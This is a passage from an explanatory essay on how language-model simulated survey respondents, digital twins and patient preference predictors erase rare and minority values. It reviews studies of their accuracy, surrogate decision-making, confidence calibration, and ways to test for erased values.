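How researchers collect answers can determine which error they see. Wang, Shan and Ku recorded the probability that each open model gave to every option, whereas Pew took one answer per simulated person. If a model always gives its most likely answer, a small difference between groups can disappear or become a complete split, just as it can when an analyst fills in each group's missing answers with that group's most common one.

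The choice of groups also matters. Pew compared its simulated respondents by party, but the profiles in Wang, Shan and Ku's study included neither party nor ideology. Models seem to exaggerate political divisions especially. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) found an average correlation of 0.26 between real people's attitudes and their political ideology, compared with 0.57 among simulated respondents based on demographic profiles. A liberal who opposes abortion, or a conservative who wants stricter gun laws, would tend to be missing from such a sample.

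Pew Research Center doesn't use simulated respondents in its published polls. Courtney Kennedy, its head of methods, says in Pew's *Q&A* on the future of polling that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. She accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but argues that the point of a poll is to ask the people themselves.

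### Right totals, wrong relationships

Filling a few gaps in a real survey should be easier than simulating every respondent, because the model can learn from the answers people did give. Holtdirk and colleagues tested this in the study described earlier, with more than 5 million imputed answers to American and German surveys. They judged each method by how well it preserved the relationship between an opinion and political ideology when answers were missing completely at random (MCAR), at random (MAR) or not at random (MNAR).

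At best, language models matched standard multiple imputation. The strongest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was given the answers of 100 similar respondents before each guess. Its typical error in estimating the relationship was within 0.004 standard deviations of the standard method's under all three kinds of missingness. Its confidence intervals were 16 to 27 per cent narrower but contained the true figure less often. It took about 15 minutes to fill in one question, while the standard method took a few seconds.

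Results depended heavily on the topic. On each of 14 Pew surveys, the standard method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true figure at least 86 per cent of the time. The rate fell as low as 76 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and 50 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. The lowest rates came from surveys about race in America and about gender and leadership, so the models would have most misled a researcher studying how opinions on these subjects relate to ideology.

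When answers were missing not at random (MNAR), language models given no examples came closest to the true overall split of answers, because they relied on general knowledge instead of the skewed recorded answers. But their intervals were among the least likely to contain the true relationship between answers and ideology. A simulated panel can therefore give roughly the right number of people who hold a view but be wrong about which people hold it.

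The reason answers are missing also affects whether a simple score can identify good methods. Holtdirk and colleagues ranked ten imputation methods by how closely their answers matched the true split, then by how accurately they recovered the relationship. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 when missingness depended only on observed data (MAR), but 0.08 when it depended on the missing answers themselves (MNAR).

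Language models draw on information that a survey file doesn't contain, which could help when people with a particular view don't answer. But the analyst can't check a model's guesses about those people, just as she can't check the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest using the models to propose assumptions for a sensitivity analysis and using standard imputation for the main estimate.

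### Twins built from hundreds of answers

If models given only a short profile answer as typical group members, a longer record might help. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from extensive data about one real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and asked the twins the same questions. The studies had 1,784 human participants and measured 164 outcomes.

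The table compares the twins with simpler alternatives. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the guess and the real answer, with distance measured as a fraction of the scale's range. The correlation shows how well the guesses track differences between people.

| What the guess was based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| A language model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
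| The same model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The same model with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins built from the long record were no more accurate than models given only demographic facts, but they were better at ranking people. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their backgrounds might guess 3 for both. Their twins might guess 3 and 5, which are just as far from the true ratings but put the two people in the right order.

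Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the model given only demographic facts (an average distance of 0.13 of the scale) than to the real person's answers (0.25). This fits the result of the regrouping test, which used much shorter records. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version they tested had an average correlation above about 0.23.

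The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Correlations were also lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, apparently because the twins leaned towards the acceptable answer. Twins may therefore fail to reveal unpopular views that people hide.

Simulated respondents did worst on rare answers in a Dutch study by Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* The researchers built them with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, using up to 34 background facts and years of earlier survey answers. In one of their two tests, GPT-5.4 matched 48 per cent of people's later answers when given no information about them and 51 per cent when given their backgrounds. The best set-up reached 54 per cent, using Gemini with backgrounds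 and also a summary of each person's past answers and the past answers most relevant to the new question.

Accuracy was similar for men and women, across age groups and across stages of family life, but it was lowest for divisive questions and for people with rare patterns of answers. Equal accuracy across groups doesn't rule out the erasure of rare values, since a model that misses a value equally rare among men and women is just as accurate for both.

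Jia and colleagues also sorted the real people into types according to their answers, and did the same for the simulated people. In eleven of the twelve set-ups, agreement between the two sortings was about 0.01 or less, on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The simulated respondents came much closer to the overall split of answers than a model with no personal information did, but they lost the combinations of answers that distinguish one kind of person from another.

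### When the model knows more about the person

The best results so far come from simulations based on long interviews. Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer speak with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from childhood to current affairs. The participants also completed surveys twice, two weeks apart, to measure how consistent their own answers were. The researchers then had a language model answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, as each person would.

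| Basis for the guess | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and other survey answers, with a model trained for the task | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often changed their own answers, so no model could be expected to reach 100 per cent. With the combined record, Claude closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. It also did as well as a conventional statistical model (72.6 per cent) that had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. Claude hadn't seen those answers.

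The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, for the task on other participants' records and answers. When they fine-tuned it with demographic profiles instead, it reached only 62.2 per cent, so most of the improvement depended on having detailed information about the person.

Richer records also reduced the tendency to treat people as types. Claude's answers from a demographic profile agreed with the person 61 per cent of the time, and with the answers it gave when told nothing about her 75 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey, it agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic answers 64 per cent. Other distortions shrank by about half:

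| | Demographic profile | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Average correlation between pairs of attitudes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The gap between the ideological groups predicted most and least accurately fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. The gap between groups with different religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Park and colleagues found no improvement in predicting people's behavior in economic games played for real money.

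Better models help as well. Wang, Shan and Ku tested five families of open models at two sizes, and in each the larger one reproduced 6 to 18 points more of the Pew group differences. These are some of their results with each person's own profile:

| Model | Real Pew differences reproduced | Typical size, relative to the real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 42% | 0.21 |
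| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 0.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 59% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 0.85 |
| Regression | 82% | 0.74 |

The differences between groups in Gemma 4 31B's answers were typically closer to their real size than the regression's were. So models don't have to flatten differences severely, and the median model's figure of one-fifth understates what good models can do. Gemma still missed or reversed two-fifths of the differences, even though it got their typical size right. The study didn't include the strongest models now available, which may do better.

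Peng and colleagues' results are much less encouraging than Park and colleagues', although both gave models long records. Park and colleagues used a newer model, but the questions probably explain more of the difference. Someone's account of her family, work and politics overlaps heavily with a survey on those topics, and less with an unfamiliar experiment about hiring algorithms.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar questions. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The report comes from Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in polling real people, but the pattern would be expected if models do best on questions with many published polls.

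Park and colleagues estimate that their two-hour interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the survey questions they scored, and some basis for inferring answers to another four in ten. For the other half, a model with only the interview had little to go on except what similar people usually say.

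## Predicting what incapacitated patients would want

Hospitals often have to guess the wishes of patients who can't answer questions. According to Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when important treatment choices arise. A wrong guess can mean that a patient dies when she wanted to live, or spends years on machines she would have refused.

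Funer and Hempeler describe the usual order of steps for making an incapacitated patient's medical decisions. Doctors should first follow any instructions the patient gave while she still could, ideally in a written advance directive. If she left none, a surrogate, usually a close relative, should make the decision she would have made, going by her values and past choices. Ethicists call this substituted judgment. If nobody knows what she valued, the surrogate should apply the best-interests standard and choose what would benefit her most, based on what a reasonable person would prefer.

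Most people never write an advance directive, and many directives don't cover the situation that arises. Much therefore depends on substituted judgment, and so on how well relatives can guess what the patient would want.

### How accurately relatives guess

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients read about imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and chose which treatments they would want. Their surrogates tried to predict these choices and were right about 68 per cent of the time.

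Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted patients' wishes no better than next of kin did. Discussing those wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy, and several studies found that doctors did worse than relatives. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71 per cent, with a range from 33 to 100 per cent. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African American dialysis patients in which only 35 per cent of patient-surrogate pairs agreed on the goals of end-of-life care.

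### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule could predict patients' choices as well as a relative could. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers even a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. Applied to scenarios from the earlier studies, this rule predicted 78.5 per cent of patients' choices correctly, while surrogates predicted 78.4 per cent. Choices in these scenarios were probably easier to predict than average.

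The rule used only the patient's medical condition, so everyone in the same scenario got the same prediction. In one national survey, 75 per cent of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicted that preference for every patient in that condition, and Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that it fails to identify those who would want treatment.

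In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. A large survey would ask people what treatment they would want in various situations and record their age, sex, religion, education and other traits. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient wanted. This resembles hot-deck imputation and also has difficulty with unusual combinations of traits. Shalowitz and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 70-year-old Native American man who has a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease. Even a large survey would include very few people like him.

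### What average accuracy hides

Suppose 100 patients are in the same condition, and 80 would want comfort care while 20 would want life-prolonging treatment. Always predicting comfort care would be right for 80 per cent of patients, well above the surrogates' 68 per cent, but wrong for all 20 who would want life-prolonging treatment.

| Method | Right among the 80 | Right among the 20 | Total right |
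|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict comfort care | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Surrogates who are 68% accurate for everyone | 54 | 14 | 68 |
| Random draws at the true rates | 64 | 4 | 68 |

If surrogates are equally accurate for everyone, they serve the minority far better than the rule does. But they also choose treatment for 26 people who didn't want it, so which is better depends on how bad each mistake is. The surrogates do less harm overall if withholding wanted treatment is at least 1.9 times as bad as giving unwanted treatment. Many people would accept that ratio, since doctors can usually stop a treatment but can't reverse a death.

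In the last row of the table, a surrogate who knows only that 80 per cent of patients want comfort care, and guesses at random in that proportion, is also right 68 per cent of the time. We therefore can't tell from the average accuracy whether surrogates know anything about the particular patient.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* gives enough detail to check. It put imagined stroke scenarios to 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. These are the results for three of them:

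| Choice | Patients with the less common wish | Surrogates who predicted it | Surrogates' accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting the common wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 5 | 1 | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 19 | 2 | 87% | 90.5% |
| Randomised trial or the drug | 43 | 9 | 74% | 78.5% |

Surrogates recognised only 12 of the 67 less common wishes, which is close to the random-draw result in the first table. Few people have discussed clot removal with their families, so relatives may do better on questions of faith or disability. But a relative who knows a patient may still fail to protect her unusual wishes.

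Using both sources together doesn't necessarily help the minority. Suppose a surrogate who is 68 per cent accurate for everyone predicts that the patient wants treatment. Among the 100 patients, surrogates would make that prediction correctly for about 14 and wrongly for about 26, so the patient still has only a 35 per cent chance of wanting treatment. A doctor who cared only about accuracy would overrule the surrogate. The surrogate would have to be more than 80 per cent accurate to change the doctor's decision, as she might be if the patient had told her their exact wishes last month.

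The weight given to the surrogate's view therefore matters as much as the prediction. Funer and Hempeler summarise three possible roles that Rid and Wendler suggested for their predictor. It could inform a discussion, set a default that the surrogate can reject, or set a stronger default that doctors follow unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values. The stronger the default, the more evidence someone must produce on behalf of a patient with a rare wish.

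### A predictor trained on one patient's records

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, propose training a language model on the patient's own words. Developers would take a model already trained on general text and fine-tune it on material such as her emails, blog posts, medical records and recorded conversations with doctors, ideally with permission she gave in advance. They could also ask her about imagined treatments while she was well, or have her make a series of choices that reveal how she weighs one value against another.

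Doctors or relatives could then ask the model which treatment the patient would want, how sure she would be, and how involved she would want her family to be. Earp and colleagues argue that such a model could work even if the patient were unlike other people, provided it had enough information about her. They give the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about tube feeding. A population-based predictor might predict that she would refuse it because most women of her age and background would, while her own writing might suggest that she would want it.

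That is the best argument that personalisation protects rare values, but it depends on what her records contain. One version of the proposal starts from a model trained on survey answers or health records from the whole population. Where her own records don't cover a question, that model would presumably predict what similar people want.

### What the tests have found

No one had fully tested the proposed language model by early 2026, but Starke, Jox and colleagues describe a related prototype they built in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They trained models on survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used facts likely to appear in health records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three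 were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

Predicting patients' wishes better than their partners do is an achievement, but a model with this overall score could still be wrong about most people with the less common wish. A useful test would report accuracy separately for people who want resuscitation and people who don't, and for smaller religious and cultural groups.

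Language models have reached similar averages. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 was given some of a patient's choices between treatments and predicted others with about 70 per cent accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five example choices to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. In a follow-up project, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note that the earlier work used data in which people's preferences were alike. It remained unclear whether the models could predict individual choices when preferences differed, as they would need to for a patient with a rare wish.

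Research on a related subject, kidney allocation, suggests that the prediction method matters. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of a person's judgements about who should receive a donated kidney. This produced little or no systematic improvement in the models' predictions of the person's other judgements. A small neural network fitted to the same examples predicted up to 82 per cent correctly, so the examples contained useful information. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that simulations of real people could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average.

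Some prototypes have reportedly scored higher. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the medical school where several of the people behind the proposal work, reports that an early system agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time. But agreement can be high because the questions are easy. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), which tested an AI agent for planning future care, cautions that its simple scenarios may have steered people towards the same answers. For example, participants strongly opposed resuscitation when the outcome was clearly poor.

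A later paper, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), suggests that personalised models might reach about 85 per cent accuracy, a figure taken from the interview-based simulations described in the previous section. But the simulations matched only 69 per cent of people's answers. The 85 per cent figure comes from dividing that accuracy by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The simulations were tested on survey questions, so the result doesn't transfer directly to medicine, but it gives no reason to expect 85 per cent accuracy in predicting patients' wishes, where surrogates reach 68 per cent.

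Any test of these predictions is also limited because incapacitated patients can't confirm the answer. Researchers have to use healthy people's responses to imagined illnesses, or study patients shortly before they lose the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues point out that this problem affects relatives' guesses just as much.

### What patients and relatives think

Most patients seem to want doctors to use a predictor if it makes surrogates more accurate. In a 2016 survey by Wendler and colleagues, nearly 80 per cent of respondents did. Most of that group wanted their families to receive the prediction and still make the decision. Only 7 per cent of all respondents wanted doctors to follow the prediction over the family's objections.

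Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Fourteen were African American, 11 white and one Asian American. Twenty-one supported using a predictor, again on condition that it improved accuracy. But nearly all thought the surrogate should decide how to use the prediction, even if the patient had wanted something different. Several feared that hospitals would use it to deny people expensive care.

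One participant worried that algorithms can discriminate. Howard and colleagues likewise warn that a predictor built mainly from the majority's views could be inaccurate for minorities. They add that even if better data made the predictor accurate, it could treat a response to injustice as an ordinary preference. For example, some African Americans want aggressive treatment at the end of life partly because they don't trust medical staff to do everything possible for them.

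### Whether statistics about others respect the patient

The main ethical objection would remain even if the predictions were accurate. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares population-based prediction with sentencing an offender according to how often people of the same race reoffend. A sentence should depend on what disposes this offender to reoffend, and a resuscitation decision should depend on what disposes this patient to want resuscitation. On this view, using the patient's race or age as a guide fails to respect her autonomy, which is her right to run her life by her own values.

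Defenders reply that a court uses statistics against the offender, while a hospital would use them to give the patient what she wants. Treating her age as evidence of a preference doesn't imply that her age caused it or that she couldn't have chosen otherwise. Some patients have no relatives and have left no record of their wishes, so statistics may be the only evidence available.

Other critics argue that a machine can't appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't demand this of relatives. If a daughter remembers that her father would refuse a ventilator, doctors can respect his wish even if she never understood his reasons.

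These replies give good reason to think that using statistics needn't be disrespectful, but they are less convincing for a patient whose wishes are unusual. Someone who doesn't know what she would want might sensibly choose whichever method is right most often. But someone who already knows she would want treatment in a coma has good reason to reject a tool that predicts comfort care for everyone like her.

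Showing people the prediction while they are well would let them object to it. Earp and colleagues credit two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, with the idea that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to correct. The draft could also influence what people say they want, particularly if they had no view before they saw it. Sharadin warns that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions has an incentive to make people's preferences easier to predict, and a draft that matches the majority's wishes could have that effect.

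A corrected draft would also answer a different objection. Funer and Hempeler argue that an advance directive is a decision the patient has made, whereas even a perfect prediction is only evidence about her. They would rather developers used AI to help people write directives. Earp and colleagues agree that directives should come first, but note that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one.

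### When a patient's own records mislead

Using a patient's own records avoids the objection to relying on statistics about other people, but those records can be a skewed sample of what the patient thinks. Critics of the personalised predictor point out that people present a polished version of themselves on social media and avoid voicing opinions that might draw criticism. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can leave out social media and rely on interviews and questionnaires. They add that people also give socially acceptable answers when they discuss future care with a doctor, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

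Marchegiani (2026) gives a harder case in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. Alice has belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she has often repeated this view in her messages and posts. She recently told a close friend that she doubts it, but she still expresses it to her family because she fears their judgement. Then a car crash leaves her unconscious. A model trained on all her messages would probably repeat the view that appears most often and predict that she wants to stay on life support.

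Alice's doubts are rare in her records because their content made her less likely to write them down. The same problem arises in a survey that people with an unpopular view decline to answer. More messages to her family would make the model more confident but not more accurate. Earp and colleagues suggest giving more weight to medically relevant sources. That would help if the doubts appeared in her health records, but Marchegiani points out that it wouldn't help here, because both views appear in private conversations from the same period. A person reading the messages could notice whom she was writing to and work out why they differed.

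### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani uses such cases to argue that a personalised predictor is never the best tool. If the patient's records show what she would want, relatives and doctors should read the relevant passages themselves, with their dates and context. If the records don't show it, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training, which makes it a population-based predictor again. It is then worse than a predictor that is openly population-based, because relatives may believe the answer came from her own words, especially if the model imitates her style.

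Starke and Jox had raised a similar worry, that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the most common view in its original training data even when the patient held the opposite one. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem. Developers can control how strongly fine-tuning changes a model, and only experiments can show whether the original data or the fine-tuning data has more influence on its answers. But fine-tuning can't supply information the records lack.

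The dilemma is still overstated, because records can contain clues that aren't explicit statements. The interviews behind those simulations, for instance, gave some basis for inferring answers people had never stated. A model might combine many such clues better than a distressed relative could. Without such clues, Marchegiani's criticism applies in full.

Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead, the patient preference retriever. Asked whether Alice would want to stay alive with severe brain damage, it would list her own statements for and against, each with its date, its source and a link to the original. If it found nothing relevant, it could return an empty list, so relatives would know that the information was still missing. Alice's single message to her friend would appear beside her many messages to her family instead of being outweighed by them.

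Marchegiani acknowledges that the tool has drawbacks. Search can miss relevant passages, and the passages it finds may conflict and leave a family unable to decide. Quoting private messages could also expose an affair or a loss of faith that the patient had kept secret. Alice's family, for example, would learn what she had been afraid to tell them. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reviewer bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

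### Predicting what would be best for the patient

A hospital could also use predictions without claiming to know what the patient would have chosen. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that intensive-care doctors often have to decide by the patient's best interests, and argue that AI could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. This argument would hold even if critics were right that impersonal information has no place in substituted judgment, which tries to reconstruct the patient's own choice.

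That avoids the autonomy objection, but it doesn't help patients with rare values. What a reasonable person would prefer is probably close to what most people prefer, so all 20 patients who wanted treatment could still receive comfort care. But the hospital would record the decision as a judgement about her welfare, not as her own wish, so a friend who knew she wanted treatment would have no prediction of her wishes to dispute.

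## How erased values can be detected

The easiest way to check for erased values is to look at the method's confidence in its guesses, but that confidence tends to be least reliable for the people the method has the least data about.

### Why a method's own confidence is a poor guide

Imputation software estimates its own accuracy with Rsq. Cahoon and colleagues compared Rsq with true r² in 2,269 African Americans and 155 Europeans, using their sequenced genomes as the reference. For variants with frequencies of 10 to 50 per cent, an Rsq of 0.5 corresponded to a true r² of about 0.42 in Europeans but only 0.23 in African Americans. Rsq was less accurate for rarer variants.

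This weakens the same study's evidence that African-ancestry populations were imputed almost as well as Europeans, because that comparison used Rsq.

Rsq reflects how firmly the software chooses between variants, not whether it chooses correctly. It can therefore be high when the software is confidently wrong, as the software was with the toy chromosome from outside the panel.

A stricter cut-off helps only if the analyst knows how strict to be, and the same score can indicate different levels of accuracy with different reference panels. *Imputation Disparities Driven by Recent Selection*, a study of 8,316 Chinese and Thai people, compared six panels. In the Chinese samples, researchers using TOPMed had to discard every variant scoring below 0.60 to 0.70 to match the accuracy that ChinaMAP, a panel of 10,155 Chinese people, reached with no cut-off.

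Geneticists have built better confidence scores than Rsq. *MagicalRsq-X* (2024) describes one trained on groups whose true genotypes are known. Its squared correlation with true r² was 7.3 to 14.4 per cent higher than Rsq's, but its performance depended largely on how genetically close the new group was to the training group. A population missing from the reference data may well be missing from the confidence score's training data too.

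Language models are also overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, especially on hard tasks. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models asked to state their confidence as a percentage give a near-maximum figure more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right.

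Those tests used questions with correct answers. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) includes a more relevant test, in which six models judged the politeness of 498 requests that five people had each scored. The models' confidence was almost unrelated to how much people disagreed, with a correlation of at most 0.14 in either direction. All the statistically significant correlations were positive, so those models were slightly more confident about requests that divided people.

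There is less evidence on whether models' confidence is less reliable for minorities. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3 was 23.8 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones in English, but the gap averaged only 6.3 points in other languages. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models' confidence changed with the race, gender and age of the person they were told to be.

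*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) comes closest to the question, although it tested a conventional machine-learning model that predicted survey answers. The model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 11.6 points for Hispanic people with college degrees, compared with 3.4 to 6.2 points for white people. But the smallest excess, 1.7 points, was for people classed as "Asian/Other" with some college education, so the model wasn't consistently more overconfident about minorities. None of these studies tested a language model's confidence about the values of minority groups, but they give good reason not to rely on it.

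Agreement between models is weak evidence that their simulated answers are accurate. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) compared three models' estimates of how warmly Americans felt towards the Democratic Party, on a scale from 0 to 100. All three correctly ranked Democrats above independents and independents above Republicans. But real Democrats averaged 73, while the three models' simulated Democrats averaged 55, 84 and 90. Tigre and Souto therefore treat disagreement between models as a reason to reject a simulated panel, but don't treat agreement as a reason to accept one.

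### Hiding values that people have stated

Developers can test a model as geneticists test imputation, by hiding values that they already know:

1. Ask a broad sample of people what they value, in private, with open questions as well as lists. Ask anyone who reports a rare value to confirm it.
2. Hide one value at a time, along with anything else in the person's record that states it outright, and give the model the rest.
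3. Record what the model infers when asked about the value by name, and also what it does in a task where the value matters.
4. Score common, minority and rare values separately.
5. Repeat the test with a simple statistical model fitted to other people's answers.

The confirmation in step 1 guards against errors like those in the census, which can make many people appear to hold a rare value when they don't. Step 3 needs both parts because naming a value gives the model a hint. A model asked "Would this user object to gelatine?" may answer yes but still suggest a gelatine dessert when the same user asks for a recipe.

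Four scores cover the main kinds of erasure. They are the share of holders the model finds, the number of people it wrongly credits with the value, the ratio of the inferred frequency to the true one, and the share of any real difference between groups that survives. Suppose a developer tests three values on 10,000 people, 2,000 of whom belong to a particular community:

| | Common value | Minority value | Rare value |
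|---|---|---|---|
| People who hold it | 6,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| People the model credits with it | 7,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Holders found | 5,400 (90%) | 300 (30%) | 2 (2%) |
| False attributions | 1,600 | 200 | 8 |
| Inferred frequency ÷ true frequency | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Group difference kept | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 91% | 98.9% |
| Holders found by the simple model | 88% | 42% | 3% |

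Thirty per cent of the community hold the minority value, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else, a gap of 25 points. The model attributes the value to 10 per cent of the community and 3.75 per cent of everyone else, a gap of 6.25 points, or a quarter of the actual gap.

Overall accuracy can mislead, because it is highest for the rare value, which the model has almost erased. The frequency ratio can also mislead if read alone, because assigning the value at random at its true rate would bring the ratio to about 1 but still miss almost everyone who holds the value.

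The last row assumes that the simple model assigns each value to as many people as the language model does, since otherwise it could find more holders by assigning the value to more people. For the common value, the two models do about equally well. For the minority value, the simple model finds many more holders, so the records contained clues that the language model didn't use. Neither model finds many holders of the rare value. The records may contain no clues to it, or 100 holders may have been too few for the simple model to learn from.

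If a value is never inferred, the model should be scored as having found none of the people who hold it. *Variants in the β-globin locus are associated with pneumonia* applies this rule to DNA. It compares imputed variants with sequence data from 2,429 African Americans and gives an r² of 0 to every variant missing from the reference panel, instead of leaving it out of the average. If the model preserves a group difference, the regrouping test described earlier can show whether it relied on the person's own record or only on their group label.

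### What a published test of this kind found

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) ran a similar test on four models, two from Anthropic and two from Meta. The models received people's demographic details and predicted their answers to 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For comparison, the researchers used half of the respondents to build a lookup table that gave the most common answer among people with similar details, then tested it on the other half.

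On the American questions, the best model and the table were both 59 per cent accurate, while a regression was 62 per cent accurate. On the international questions, the table was 39 per cent accurate, and the models were 11 to 22 points worse. The table had the same advantage as Wang, Shan and Ku's regression, but a company that already has other people's answers to a question would do better with the table.

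The models also got group differences wrong, making them too large. Political views accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but for up to 67 per cent in the simulated answers. Chen and colleagues found that a team using the simulated answers to decide which group held an attitude most strongly would have chosen the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases.

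Wang, Shan and Ku found that differences mostly shrank, so a useful test has to penalise differences that are too large as well as those that are too small. A score that rewarded larger differences would have favoured the models that stereotyped most. Averages across groups can also hide these errors. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, examined more than 70,000 simulated answers and found that adding a personal profile made no clear difference to overall accuracy. Answers to most questions barely changed, but those for a few questions and some underrepresented groups were distorted far more than the rest.

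Chen and colleagues tested the models on about 100 people per question. That is enough to measure overall accuracy, but a value held by one person in a hundred would turn up about once.

### How many people to ask

If a share *q* of the population holds a value, the chance that a random sample of *n* people includes at least one holder is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person who holds a value, a sample needs a size *n* of about 3/*q*, where *q* is the share of the population that holds it. Finding one holder shows that the value exists, but measuring how often a model recognises it takes many more holders. With 100 holders, the margin of error on the share whose value the model recognises is at most about 10 percentage points.

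| Share who hold the value | People needed for a 95% chance of one holder | People needed for about 100 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100,000 |

It takes a random sample of about 3,000 people to be fairly sure of including one who holds a value that one person in a thousand holds. If nobody in a sample of that size holds a value, fewer than one person in a thousand probably holds it. Both figures assume that people answer honestly. If only 30 per cent of holders would admit to the value, the sample would need about 10,000 people.

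Few developers will question 100,000 people at length. A cheaper design uses two samples. The first is made up of people who hold the value, found through a short screening question or through organisations they belong to, and shows what share of them the model identifies. The second is an ordinary random sample, which shows how often the model wrongly credits other people with the value.

People who hold the value and were recruited through a church or a campaign group are probably more open about it than other holders, and so easier to identify. The share identified among them is best read as an upper limit for all holders.

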